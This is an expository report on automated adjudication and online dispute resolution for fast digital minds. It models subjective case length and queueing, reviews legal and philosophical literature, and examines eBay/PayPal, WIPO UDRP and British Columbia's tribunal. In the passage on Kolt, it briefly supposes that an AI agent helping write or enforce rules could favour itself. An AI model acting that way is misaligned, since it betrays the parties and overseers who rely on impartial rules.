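# Automated adjudication and online dispute resolution for fast digital minds

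## Disputes, digital minds and subjective time

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide disputes, with or without a human to check the result. Online marketplaces and some courts already rely on it, mostly because they have more cases than their staff can hear. Writers on digital minds, which would run on computer hardware, are also interested in it because such minds might live much faster than the people who staff courts. A case that takes a human judge a year could be decided too late to matter to the parties. No court for digital minds exists, so anyone who asks whether one could be both quick and fair has to argue from related examples.

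Suppose one digital mind pays another in advance for a market survey that never arrives, and the seller insists that it sent the file. If both run a thousand times as fast as a human, a human court that takes a year to decide the case would keep them waiting a thousand subjective years, and even a one-hour recess would last about six weeks for them.

### Terms and stages

A digital mind may be an AI built by engineers or an emulation, which is a model of a scanned human brain running on a computer. Wall-clock time is the time an ordinary clock shows. Subjective time is the time the mind experiences. The working assumption is that subjective time equals wall-clock time multiplied by a speed-up factor, k, which is how many times faster than a human the mind runs. In the survey dispute, k is 1,000.

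Adjudication means that a third party decides the dispute and the loser has to accept the result. A mediator only helps the parties to agree, and either of them can walk away. Arbitration is private adjudication to which the parties consent, usually in the contract itself, before any dispute arises. Lawyers call the binding decision an award. Online dispute resolution (ODR) is negotiation, mediation or adjudication through software, whether or not a human decides the outcome.

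Almost any case, fast or slow, goes through the same stages:

1. Filing: the buyer lodges a claim.
2. Notice: the seller learns of the claim and gets time to answer.
3. Evidence: both sides hand over the contract, their messages and the delivery logs.
4. Argument: each side explains why the evidence and the rules favour it.
5. Decision: the judge or arbitrator rules, normally with reasons.
6. Enforcement: somebody makes the loser comply, for instance by moving the money.
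7. Appeal: the loser asks a second body to correct the decision, often before enforcement goes ahead.

A system can be fast at one stage and too slow at the next. An instant ruling is of little use to the buyer if the refund then takes a month, which is more than eighty subjective years at k = 1,000.

### Where the question comes from

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative theses, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) state the assumption about subjective time most plainly. They propose that subjective time is proportional to speed of computation, so running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience, in quantity and quality. They also propose that a system is conscious if it carries out the right computations, whatever it is made of. If only the computations matter, the hardware's speed does not change the experience they produce, and a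 mind at k = 1,000 has a thousand hours of experience in one hour of clock time.

Bostrom and Shulman worry about speed mainly on behalf of slower humans. Suppose wars, revolutions and seizures of property continue at their historical intervals, but measured in the subjective time of digital minds. An upheaval that came once a century for minds at k = 1,000 would come about every five weeks of clock time, and a person who lived to eighty would have to survive 800 of them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace and social and economic protections. Those protections presumably include secure contracts and property, which would require somebody to decide cases as fast as they arise.

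One device they suggest is the "treaty bot", an AI built to enforce an agreement, a constitution or a law, including terms that require judgment and would be hard to specify in an ordinary contract. Many such bots would need to be at least as capable as a human. It may be difficult to make one that both parties can trust. Two rivals could build the bot together so that both understand it, but this fails if one cannot spot a flaw the other has hidden. Or the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it, but this fails if the less skilled party cannot build anything good enough. Two digital minds choosing an automated judge would face the same difficulty whenever one is much cleverer than the other.

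Bostrom and Shulman also imagine AI as a neutral arbiter of factual disagreements, which could save deals that now fail because nobody can show clearly what counts as a breach. In the survey dispute, the arbiter would establish whether the seller sent the file and whether it matched the order. They say the AI's statements would have to be honest and accurate, people would need some way to verify this, and enough people would have to trust the result for it to settle a controversy. The proposal covers only questions of fact, so it doesn't extend to whether a late survey entitles the buyer to a full refund, which depends on the contract and the law.

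*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), an economist's account of what a society of emulations would look like, puts the typical emulation's speed at about k = 1,000. Hanson explained the economic reasoning for this figure on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast. Factories could produce emulations as fast as they could produce hardware, so the economy might double every month or so, compared with about every fifteen years today. Minds modelled on brains grow rigid with experience, and after roughly a subjective century they can no longer compete with younger ones. An emulation therefore does best at a speed that fits its whole career into one doubling of the economy, before the work it trained for has changed. At k = 1,000, a month contains about 83 subjective years, which is close to the century after which a mind can no longer compete.

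So within wide physical limits, k depends on economics. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. His estimate of k depends on how fast the economy grows, and would be 100 if the economy doubled once a year. It also assumes minds that age as brains do, which an AI built some other way might not. His forecast of the order of events has not held up well either. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, but AI is already well past that and emulations are still not close. It seems best to treat k = 1,000 as a worked example. The problem would remain even if k were only 100, because a one-year case would still last a subjective century.

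*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming emulations. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, describes three roles in the legal system for AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little or no supervision. They are subjects of law in practice, because an agent that scrapes a website can break the site's terms of service whatever its legal status. They become "consumers" of law when they sign contracts and turn to courts over them. One of Kolt's examples is an agent that buys market data, never receives it and sues, and the survey dispute is a version of that case. Finally, they make and enforce law. A city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American federal judges have used it to research and draft opinions.

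An agent that helps write or enforce the rules could go easy on itself. Kolt also warns that AI working at superhuman speed might produce new rules faster than anyone else could learn them. A fast court could face the same problem, since its past rulings would accumulate just as quickly. For now, the data buyer could not sue in its own name because AI agents lack legal personhood and standing, the right to bring a case, though Kolt mentions that they can already hire humans through online platforms to act for them.

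### Whether the wait is bad in itself

Much of the survey example's force comes from imagining having to sit through a thousand years of litigation. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, gives reasons to distrust this intuition. He argues that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible that a pain is worse for you because it feels longer, if its intensity and clock duration stay the same. The paper has since appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Noûs* (Mogensen, 2025).

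He looks at what felt duration might consist in. On one theory, time seems to slow down when your thoughts speed up relative to events around you, which would explain why people in car crashes report that seconds stretched into minutes. But a toothache is no worse merely because more thoughts go by while it lasts. (Faster thinking might happen to make the pain more intense, but that would be a different effect.)

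On another theory, experience comes in discrete frames, like film, and felt duration is the number of frames. Mogensen asks why the number should matter. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and we should want to compare its pains with ours even though it would have no sensible frame count. On the most general defence he can find, consciousness flickers, with percepts of x milliseconds separated by blank gaps of y milliseconds, and extra frames would fill the gaps with pain. This would make a pain worse by a factor of at most 1 + y/x, so a thousandfold increase would require that we are conscious for only a thousandth of our waking lives. Even then, the harm would lie in the additional clock time that the pain fills.

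People who doubt all this usually have a thought experiment about simulation in mind. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, and after her death a computer replays her life, sometimes over decades and sometimes in under an hour. Every run contains the same experiences in the same order, and the simulated Simone cannot tell how fast it is going. It seems, then, that each life goes equally well as far as feelings are concerned. Bostrom and Shulman propose something very similar.

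He answers that "cannot tell the difference" requires some way of matching the moments of one life with those of another. Matching them by the clock makes the fast and slow Simones differ almost all the time. Matching them by subjective time makes the argument circular. If any matching is allowed, two seconds of unvarying pain become indistinguishable from one for a mind with almost no memory, though two seconds are clearly worse. Adding that each run performs the same computation does not help, because abstract models of computation leave out elapsed time, which he regards as a gap in the models.

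The formula for subjective time may fail even before questions of welfare arise. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea of conscious machines, includes a puzzle about whether an experience stretches if the computation is paused partway through for a thousand years, or whether the subject feels nothing during the pause. Some philosophers respond by making correct timing part of the computation's definition. On that view, a mind running at k = 1,000 might not have the original's experiences at all.

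Mogensen's case is negative. He does not argue that clock time is the right measure, and he gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally. He also admits that the intuition is hard to give up. He shows that the Simone argument begs the question, but this does not show that its conclusion is false. Still, his case makes it unsafe to simply multiply the misery of a year's wait by a thousand.

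### Reasons for speed that do not depend on felt time

Misery is only part of the harm a slow court does to the buyer, and probably the smaller part. The buyer wanted to act on the survey, but by the time the court rules, the market the survey was meant to describe no longer exists. On Hanson's assumptions, the economy doubles twelve times while the case is pending, growing about four-thousandfold. If a payment were frozen throughout, its share of the economy would fall to about one four-thousandth of what it was. Ten working lives would also have passed, and both parties would be long retired. A court could add interest to the sum, but it could not give back the deals the buyer would have made. All of this would hold even if the two minds had switched themselves off until the judgment and felt nothing.

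Slow judgment also weakens contracts that never reach a court. A seller who expects no ruling for a subjective millennium has little reason to deliver, and can take money from many other buyers before the first judgment. Buyers would presumably stop paying in advance, and deals between strangers would become rarer.

Other interests involve no feeling. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that digital minds might lack many conscious experiences and still have strong desires. If desires count morally, a court that lets a mind's purpose lapse has harmed it, whether or not it felt pain. The objection still has some force, because Mogensen notes that some philosophers give more weight to desires that last longer, and they would still need to decide which clock to use. But a desire to have a survey by a deadline goes unmet if the survey is late, whichever clock is used.

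The same mismatch can arise without digital minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that when technology accelerates and an institution keeps a rigid schedule, the institution in effect slows down. It illustrates this by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so that they have a tenth of the time to think about the same changes. Courts seem to be a clear example because they have fixed periods for filing and reply.

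Today's AI agents are the closest observable thing to fast litigants. They act quickly, but nobody has established that they are minds with interests. Bostrom and Shulman say it is not obvious whether current systems are conscious to any degree, though some clearly pursue goals. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, one participant found it "pretty plausible" that leading language models have subjective experiences. The survey also asked how long after the first digital mind the total welfare capacity of digital minds would match that of a billion humans. The median answer was five years, and the mean, excluding those who answered "never", was 89.

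This makes agents a partial stand-in for digital minds. Their disputes can show how fast software can take in a claim, weigh the evidence and move the money. They show much less about what a fair hearing would require for a party with something of its own to lose, because when an agent's purchase goes wrong today, the person or company behind it bears the loss.

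## How long a case would last for a fast mind

Faster judges would shorten only part of a case, because parties also spend much of it waiting for things that don't depend on how fast anyone thinks. A simple model separates this waiting from the time spent thinking. The model is this report's own, not one from the literature, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

### A formula for subjective length

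Let C be the hours of thinking that a case needs at human speed, which includes reading the file, weighing the arguments and writing the reasons. The deciders may be judges, arbitrators or software. If they run at m times human speed, they need C/m hours on the clock. Let F be the hours of delay that no faster thinking would remove. The case then takes F + C/m hours of wall-clock time, and for a party running at speed k its subjective length in hours is

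*k(F + C/m)*

In the dispute over the missing market survey, C = 40 hours and k = 1,000. A human judge (m = 1) who worked without a break would finish in 40 hours, which is about four and a half years for the buyer and seller. A more realistic judge would start on Monday morning and finish on Friday afternoon, 104 hours later. The 64 hours off duty count towards F, so the parties would wait almost twelve years.

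If the judge runs as fast as the parties (m = k), the formula becomes kF + C. Deliberation then takes 2.4 minutes on the clock and 40 hours of the parties' own time, the same 40 hours that two humans would experience with a human judge. The parties experience 40 hours whatever the value of k, so a fast judge removes all the extra waiting caused by slow deliberation. But a fast judge doesn't reduce F, which is still multiplied by k. One second of network delay adds about 17 subjective minutes. A one-day wait for a human signature adds about 2.7 subjective years, which is 600 times as long as the deliberation.

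Making the judge even faster than the parties would hardly shorten the case. At m = 10,000, deliberation would fall from 40 subjective hours to four, but the signature would still take 2.7 subjective years.

The formula can also be used to set a limit on delay. Suppose the parties would accept a case that lasts one subjective month, or 720 hours. Deliberation takes 40 of these, leaving 680, which is about 41 minutes of clock time at k = 1,000. Notice, evidence, human approval and everything else would have to fit into those 41 minutes, or into about two and a half seconds at k = 1,000,000.

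### Delays that faster thinking cannot remove

The clock times below are rough guesses, except for the fibre delay, which follows from the speed of light in glass.

| Delay | Clock time | At k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre round trip to the far side of the Earth | 0.2 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days |
| A human reads a summary and approves it | 5 minutes | 3.5 days | 9.5 years |
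| Interview with a human witness | 1 hour | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| Wait for a human signature | 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| Laboratory test on an object | 2 days | 5.5 years | 5,500 years |

Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in fibre, and the far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometres away, so a question and its answer take at least 0.2 seconds. At k = 1,000, one exchange is a minor nuisance, but a hearing with 200 of them would involve 11 subjective hours of waiting. At k = 1,000,000, the wait would be 15 months. The judge would then need 0.14 seconds of real time to think through the entire case, less than it takes to ask a distant party one question and receive the answer.

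Parties could avoid most of this delay by moving closer to the judge. If all three run on machines within 100 metres of each other, a round trip takes about a millionth of a second, or one subjective second even at k = 1,000,000. A digital mind could send a copy of itself to the court's data centre, but it might refuse to run on hardware that somebody else controls. Hanson expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds, which could expose their secrets or end in slavery.

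Physical evidence and human witnesses are harder to deal with because the delay comes from the world the dispute is about. The survey dispute is a favourable case because the contract, messages and delivery logs are all digital, and if they sit in the same data centre as the court, F could be far below a second. But if the buyer complains instead that the file misreported what human customers want, somebody may have to ask the customers, and at k = 1,000 the parties then wait at least six weeks. Interviewing ten customers at once would take no longer than interviewing one, because F is the time taken by the longest chain of steps that have to happen in order, not the sum of all the steps.

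Unlike the other delays, human approval is a choice. A community could require a human to sign each judgment before it takes effect, but would then have to wait the 2.7 years, or at least the three and a half days that a very prompt human would need. It could instead let judgments take effect at once and have a human check them later, but a wrong decision would then stand until somebody reversed it. Rules can add delay in the same way if they set periods in clock time, as online marketplaces do for replies and blockchain juries do for votes. Setting those periods in subjective time would remove that part of F.

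It seems that even at very high k, disputes about digital goods between minds in the same place could end within a subjective week, but disputes that depend on a human or a physical object would take longer.

### Queues and the number of judges

So far the case has gone straight to a judge. If other cases are ahead of it, the wait depends on how close the court runs to its capacity. For a single judge who takes cases one at a time, standard queueing theory gives the average time from filing to decision as

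*1/(capacity − arrivals)*

with both counted in cases per hour. (Strictly, this requires cases to arrive at random and their lengths to follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few very long ones.) The result includes the judge's work on the case itself, so it replaces C/m in the earlier formula.

A judge at m = 1,000 who needs 40 hours of thinking for an average case can decide 25 cases per clock hour. If 20 cases arrive each hour, the average time from filing to decision is 12 minutes on the clock, or about eight days for parties at k = 1,000. If 24 arrive, it is an hour, or six subjective weeks. If 24.9 arrive, it is ten hours, or more than a subjective year. An increase of less than 4 percent in filings, from 24 to 24.9, therefore makes the average case take ten times as long. At 25 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

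Real disputes would probably be less regular than the formula assumes. It treats each claim as independent of the others, but a fault in widely used software could produce thousands of claims in the same second.

The number of new cases grows with both the number of minds and their speed, because a mind that lives a thousand years in one calendar year gets into a thousand years' worth of disputes. Suppose a million minds run at k = 1,000 and each brings one case per subjective century. They would file ten million cases a year, which would take 400 million hours of thinking at 40 hours per case. That would require 200,000 human judges working 2,000 hours a year, or one for every five minds. At k = 1,000,000 it would require 200 million, or 200 for each mind. If the judges instead ran at the parties' speed and never slept, 46 could do the work at any k, plus some spare capacity to keep the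 queue short. More judges would then be needed only if the population grew or the parties had more disputes per subjective year.

The 46 would be expensive to run. Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show that brain emulation splits easily into parallel tasks, so an emulation runs faster on more processors. If hardware cost rises in proportion to speed, as he expects over a wide range, a judge at m = 1,000 costs as much to run as a thousand judges at human speed. That judge also does a thousand times as much work, so the cost per case is the same, but each case takes 2.4 minutes instead of 40 hours. On these assumptions there is little reason to run judges slowly. Keeping waits short costs extra because some hardware sits idle. A judge who can handle 25 cases an hour but receives 20 has nothing to do for a fifth of the time.

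This may not hold for AI judges built like today's language models. These models produce text one piece at a time, and extra processors help them handle many cases at once more than they help them finish any one case sooner. Adding processors would therefore shorten the queue but leave C/m much the same.

### Whether cheap courts attract more cases

One case per mind per century was an arbitrary assumption, and a fast, cheap court might change that rate. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) looks at this question for human courts. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that AI makes lawyers more productive at two kinds of work, with opposite effects on the demand for courts.

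*AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) models how cheaper drafting and cheaper lawsuits affect the number of disputes. Cheaper drafting lets the parties fill more of the gaps in a contract in advance, so fewer disputes arise. Thompson calls this the contracting effect. Cheaper lawsuits make filling those gaps less worthwhile, since the parties can leave the matter to a court if it comes up. This is part of the litigation effect, and it adds disputes. Which effect is larger depends on which cost falls further and on the kind of deal. In the model, large construction projects are likely to end up with fuller contracts and fewer lawsuits, while trade in commodities and mass-produced goods could see the opposite. Where the parties have no contract, as in most accidents, only the litigation effect operates and lawsuits should increase.

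The litigation effect also makes settlement less likely. Suppose the survey buyer claims $10,000 and puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, while the seller puts it at 50 percent. If a lawsuit costs each side $2,000, the buyer expects to net $5,000 from suing and the seller expects to lose $7,000, so both would prefer any settlement between those amounts. If a lawsuit costs each side only $100, the buyer wants at least $6,900 and the seller will pay at most $5,100, so they go to court even though their estimates of the buyer's chances haven't changed.

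A fuller contract would not have helped this buyer much, because the dispute is about whether the file arrived. Thompson mentions the cost of verifying what happened as a separate reason contracts stay incomplete, and he doubts that text-generating AI will reduce it.

More cases also give courts more chances to change precedent. Thompson builds on 1977 work by Paul Rubin and George Priest, who argued that people challenge wasteful legal rules more often than efficient ones, so courts are more likely to overturn the wasteful ones. More lawsuits should therefore improve the law faster. The common law took decades to adjust to railroads, but Thompson thinks accident law might adjust to driverless cars in ten years or less. He calls this rapid change "hyperlaw" and also sees drawbacks. Investors may hold back if they cannot predict the rules, and litigants may present contract disputes as accident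 cases to use the faster-changing body of law.

If fast minds each sued as often per subjective year as a human does per calendar year, precedent would change at a normal pace for them but a thousand times faster than normal for any human trying to follow it. This is the problem Kolt raised about rules that appear faster than others can learn them, and it would arise even if fast minds were no more litigious than humans. The minds themselves would live under hyperlaw only if cheap courts also made them sue more. It is less clear that their law would improve, because the mechanism from 1977 requires people to be selective about which rules they fight over. If lawsuits cost almost nothing, they may fight over good rules as readily as bad ones.

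### Adversaries and human deciders

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, are more doubtful that productivity gains from AI will benefit people who need a dispute settled. They treat AI as a normal technology whose effects depend on how institutions absorb it. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and briefs, from what clients want, such as an end to the dispute. A lawsuit is a contest, so a brief has to be better than the other side's. If AI doubles how much both sides can write, both write twice as much and neither gets closer to winning.

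Their main precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The number of documents grew sharply, and lawyers used requests and bulk deliveries to run up each other's costs, even though digital search should have made discovery cheaper. Large companies reported that their average costs in major cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence on discovery is thin and does not prove that digitisation was to blame.

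Their argument means that C in the formula is not a constant. If two fast minds can each produce ten times as much argument and the judge has to read it all, 40 hours become 400, even if the judge runs at the parties' speed. The case would last about 17 subjective days instead of less than two, and the court would need ten times as many judges. Limits on the length of filings, which courts already impose, could hold C down.

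Their other objection is that human deciders limit the gain. However fast the lawyers' software gets, a human judge reads at human speed, and if filings surge will either take longer or delegate more. The formula supports this, since with m = 1 the deliberation alone takes 40k hours. But the limit applies only where a human decides. Curl and colleagues want to keep human judges for legal, moral and technical reasons, and they acknowledge that the value they place on human involvement is a normative position, not an empirical claim. They would still let parties choose AI arbitration if both freely agreed to it. For digital minds at k = 1,000, the choice would be much starker than for humans, because every hour a human judge spent on their case would last about six weeks for them.

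American federal courts offer an early look at what happens when filing gets easier but human judges still decide the cases. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11 percent involved someone without a lawyer. By the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8 percent, and the number of such cases had almost doubled, to 41,490. The growth came mainly in types of case where writing the complaint is most of the work, such as civil rights claims, and hardly at all in fields like patents. By mid-2025, courts were also recording 158 percent more filings, orders and other docket entries in the first 180 days of these cases, because there were more cases and each generated more entries. Yet the share of cases that ended within 180 days did not change.

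If the courts had been close to capacity, neither the queueing formula nor the escalation argument would have predicted that last result. The courts may have had spare capacity, or judges may be giving each filing less attention, but we cannot tell which from case durations.

It is also uncertain how much of the surge AI caused. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) found a similar jump, with filings by plaintiffs without lawyers rising by about 55 percent while all civil filings rose by 2.9 percent. Both papers present this as a pattern over time, not as proof of cause. Both also report tests for AI-written text, but such tests are unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) describes a detector that flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same California complaints, depending on its settings. The case counts are much more reliable than the estimates of AI use.

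Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reads Shah and Levy's figures more hopefully, as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court without lawyers and perhaps even win. Cohen-Sasson's results support only the claim about getting to court. The complaints that looked AI-written cited more law, but courts dismissed 61 percent of them, compared with 54 percent of the others, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often.

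### How courts respond to volume

Arbel, in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), expects a much larger increase in litigation and thinks a doubling in the United States is "not implausible". About 120 million legal problems go unresolved there each year, many because help costs too much, and AI lowers that barrier at every step from recognising a legal wrong to drafting the complaint. He says readers should consider his central claim disproven if no meaningful effect has appeared within five to eight years.

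He worries more about how courts will respond. He describes "legal thermostats", rules that judges and legislatures tighten when caseloads rise. Filing fees are the simplest example. Two Supreme Court decisions, in 2007 and 2009, required complaints to show a plausible claim, which mainly affected filings by people without lawyers. Courts can also narrow the rights themselves, so people who can finally afford to sue have fewer grounds for doing so. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reported a sign of the same pressure in Canada, where Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court gave litigants the warning quoted in the title.

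Some thermostats would fail against fast minds. Arbel compares the plausibility requirement to a "proof of work", a task that takes enough effort to deter anyone with a weak case. AI can write a plausible complaint with almost no effort, so the requirement no longer separates strong cases from weak ones. A fee would still deter filings because it requires money rather than effort, but it deters the poor most. Hiring more judges would avoid the problem, but he calculates that even the entire American budget for civil legal aid, $2.7 billion, would expand the federal courts by at most 30 percent. He therefore recommends giving judges AI tools that summarise filings and answer questions about them, while keeping judges responsible for the decisions. In the formula, this reduces C for a human judge but leaves m at 1, so it would help parties at k = 1,000 only modestly.

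Wilf-Townsend (2026) writes in *The transaction explosion and the cost of judgment* that the pressure on courts is much older than AI. Over the past century, the number of transactions that can go wrong has grown enormously, and the time of legally trained experts has become much more expensive. Because American law treats due process as a balance of costs and benefits, he argues that the procedure owed to each party can change as judgment becomes more expensive, and that courts should use that freedom to experiment with handling disputes in bulk.

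The same reasoning might work in reverse for digital minds. If a court can copy one well-trained judge without limit, expert judgment need not be scarce, and the balance could favour more procedure per case. But the court would first need a judge good enough to copy, and the timing model doesn't help to find one. A court that decided every case by tossing a coin would do extremely well on the formula, because C and F would be close to zero and there would never be a queue. Less extreme versions already exist. Curl and colleagues describe American state courts that coped with millions of debt claims by handing cases to assistants or holding "judgeless courtrooms" with lax rules of evidence. More than 70 percent of people sued for debt lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims against them have no merit.

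## Commercial platforms that settle disputes by the million

Online marketplaces have settled disputes in bulk for more than twenty years, and eBay's system is the best documented. It began as a small experiment in 1999, when eBay linked to a mediation service that Ethan Katsh ran at the University of Massachusetts. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*, Katsh recalls that about 200 disputes arrived in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before. In 2003 eBay took the work in-house and hired Colin Rule, a mediator, who directed online dispute resolution for eBay and PayPal, its payments arm at the time, until 2011. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from him.

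### How a case moves through eBay and PayPal

*Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) describes a process with three steps: diagnosis, negotiation and decision. Each step settles some cases and passes on the rest. Either party can move the case to the next step without the other's consent, so a seller can't stall by refusing to talk.

The buyer first filled in forms that sorted the complaint into a known type. Most complaints about items were that the item never arrived or did not match its description. The buyer's answers to further questions, such as whether the item was broken, counterfeit or the wrong colour, narrowed down the problem and pointed to likely solutions. Some cases ended at this step. For example, a buyer who was worried after four days might learn that parcels from the seller's area took seven days on average.

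Negotiation came next, and the software wrote the buyer's opening message from the answers on the forms. Buyers had no free-text box because they were often angry, and eBay's data showed that a hostile first message usually soured the whole exchange. Sellers could write freely, since those who feared a bad review had good reason to be polite.

If the parties still disagreed, eBay or PayPal decided. Rule said in a podcast interview, ABA Journal's *How AI Has Supercharged Dispute Resolution and Arbitration* (2026), that the software used if-then rules rather than AI to route each case. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020), a study by researchers at eBay and the Hebrew University, gives an example of such a rule: if tracking shows that the item has not arrived and the seller does not respond, the buyer wins. Cases that needed more judgment went to staff,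 who followed a decision tree and could sometimes finish only a handful an hour.

Because the platform controls the money, it can enforce its decision almost as quickly as it makes it, and the winner doesn't have to collect from the loser. PayPal holds the disputed payment as soon as the buyer files. The parties have up to 20 days to settle, and if one escalates the case, PayPal decides within 10 days and either refunds the buyer or releases the payment to the seller. eBay may also hold the disputed amount, according to its *Manage returns, missing items and refunds for sellers*. If eBay rules for the buyer, it pays the refund itself and then recovers the money from the seller.

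eBay went further with complaints that a buyer had won an auction and not paid. Rule designed this process to run without staff. The seller entered the item number, and the buyer had seven days to reply that they had paid, would pay now or did not want to pay. The seller could then close the case and give the buyer a "strike", and the software suspended buyers who collected too many strikes too quickly. A buyer could appeal, but did not know that the software granted every first appeal automatically. Because 98 percent of appeals were against a first strike, millions of cases produced only a few thousand appeals a year for people to read.

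Granting every first appeal is an easy way to correct mistakes when the penalty is a warning. It would not work in the dispute over the missing market survey, because whoever lost the first decision would get the money.

### Where the 60 million figure comes from

Writers on online dispute resolution often repeat that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year and settles 90 percent of them without staff. The earliest dated source for both numbers seems to be Rule (2010), *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*, slides from a talk in Washington. He gave the same numbers to the ABA Journal in May 2026, fifteen years after leaving eBay. Other sources lead back to him. Tsurel and colleagues, some of whom worked at eBay, cite him for the 60 million, and Legal IT Insider's *Susskind poster child Modria gains profile in the US* attributes both figures to Modria, the company he co-founded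 to sell the technology elsewhere. Neither eBay nor PayPal appears to have published a newer count, so the figures are best read as describing the two companies around 2010.

The 90 percent is the share of cases that no eBay employee touched. Most cases ended amicably, according to Rule's slides, so the figure includes disputes that buyers and sellers settled by themselves. We don't know what share the software decided. Tsurel and colleagues wrote ten years later that people resolve most disputes, which may be compatible with Rule's figure if they meant the disputes that the parties failed to settle. Even on Rule's figures, staff had to deal with six million cases a year. At five an hour, that would take about 600 people working full time.

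### Whether users came back

In *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012), Rule reported on what buyers did after a dispute. He wanted to justify the system to executives, and satisfaction surveys were little help because people's answers depended on whether they had won. The company could also raise the scores for a while by paying out more claims.

His team instead took several hundred thousand accounts with a purchase in a particular month and compared those that filed a dispute that month with those that did not. For each account, they divided the value of its payments in the three months afterwards by the value in the three months before. The ratio averaged about 108 percent for buyers without a dispute and 114 percent for buyers with one. Buyers who won also averaged 114 percent, and those who settled amicably with the seller averaged 117 percent. Even buyers who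 lost increased their spending more than those who had not filed. Only buyers whose cases took more than six weeks, fewer than 1 percent of the accounts, bought less than before.

Rule concluded that buyers trust a marketplace more once they have seen it deal with a problem, and that delay destroys this benefit. He later said in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* that eBay users would rather lose quickly than win slowly, and that 12 days counted as slow. The 2012 results do not establish this preference, because they do not compare users who lost quickly with users who won slowly.

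The study also doesn't prove that disputes made anyone spend more. Rule calls it a backward-looking A/B test, but a real A/B test assigns people to groups at random, and these buyers chose whether to complain. Those who filed may already have intended to keep using the site. The link was strongest among buyers filing their first dispute, many of whom may have been new users whose spending was growing anyway. Cases that last more than six weeks are probably nastier than average, so something other than the delay may have driven those buyers away.

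By contrast, Tsurel and colleagues found that winners made 86 percent as many purchases after a dispute as before, and losers 82 percent. They compared purchases by 532,552 buyers in the seven weeks before and after a dispute, choosing periods with no other dispute. This study is also limited, because it had no comparison group of buyers without disputes. Purchases rose just before the dispute, and if that happened because people who buy more run into more problems, some fall afterwards would be normal.

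Both studies found that winners stayed somewhat more active than losers, but one found that buying increased after a dispute and the other found that it decreased. Neither measured whether the decisions were right, and a buyer who wrongly won a refund might well come back and spend more. The studies also didn't follow the sellers who had to pay.

### Three slower designs

Domain-name disputes are about as uniform as eBay's, but human experts decide them. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, adopted the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) in 1999. It lets trademark owners recover domain names from people who registered them in bad faith. The busiest provider is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. It handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes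 in 2025* (2026). WIPO has resolved just over 80,000 disputes in 25 years, about as many as eBay would receive in half a day at 60 million a year.

Enforcement under the UDRP resembles eBay's because the registrar, the company that manages the domain name's registration, controls the disputed name. According to CircleID's *How Long Does a UDRP Case Take* (2017), the panel normally has 14 days from its appointment to decide, and the registrar then waits 10 business days before transferring the name, to give the loser time to go to court. REVERA's *WIPO introduces one-month fast-track for domain disputes* reports that WIPO now offers a faster track for $4,000. A lawyer who tried it writes in GigaLaw's *What I Learned When I Filed an 'Expedited' UDRP Complaint at WIPO* that the decision takes a month and the transfer about six weeks.

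British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is closer to an ordinary court. It decides small claims of up to $5,000, condominium disputes and some claims about vehicle accidents. Nearly everyone who uses it does so online. They first answer questions about their problem in an automated guide, which offers legal information and template letters. The parties can then negotiate on the tribunal's platform, and a case manager helps them if they get stuck. If they still can't agree, a human tribunal member makes a decision that courts can enforce.

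According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*, people used the guide 35,146 times that year, and a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal suggests many people solved the problem themselves, though some presumably gave up. Of the cases it closed, 54 percent ended in withdrawal or agreement and 23 percent in a final decision. Most of the rest were default decisions against people who never responded.

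The tribunal has also become much slower. The average time to close a case rose from 150 days to 277 in two years. It received 8,806 claims and closed 6,928, so its backlog grew to 8,044, as the queueing formula predicts when cases arrive faster than a court can decide them. Moving the paperwork online made claims easier to file but did not supply more people to decide them, and the tribunal blames a budget that has not kept up with demand. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's figures for one month in 2026 add up to 9,874 open cases.

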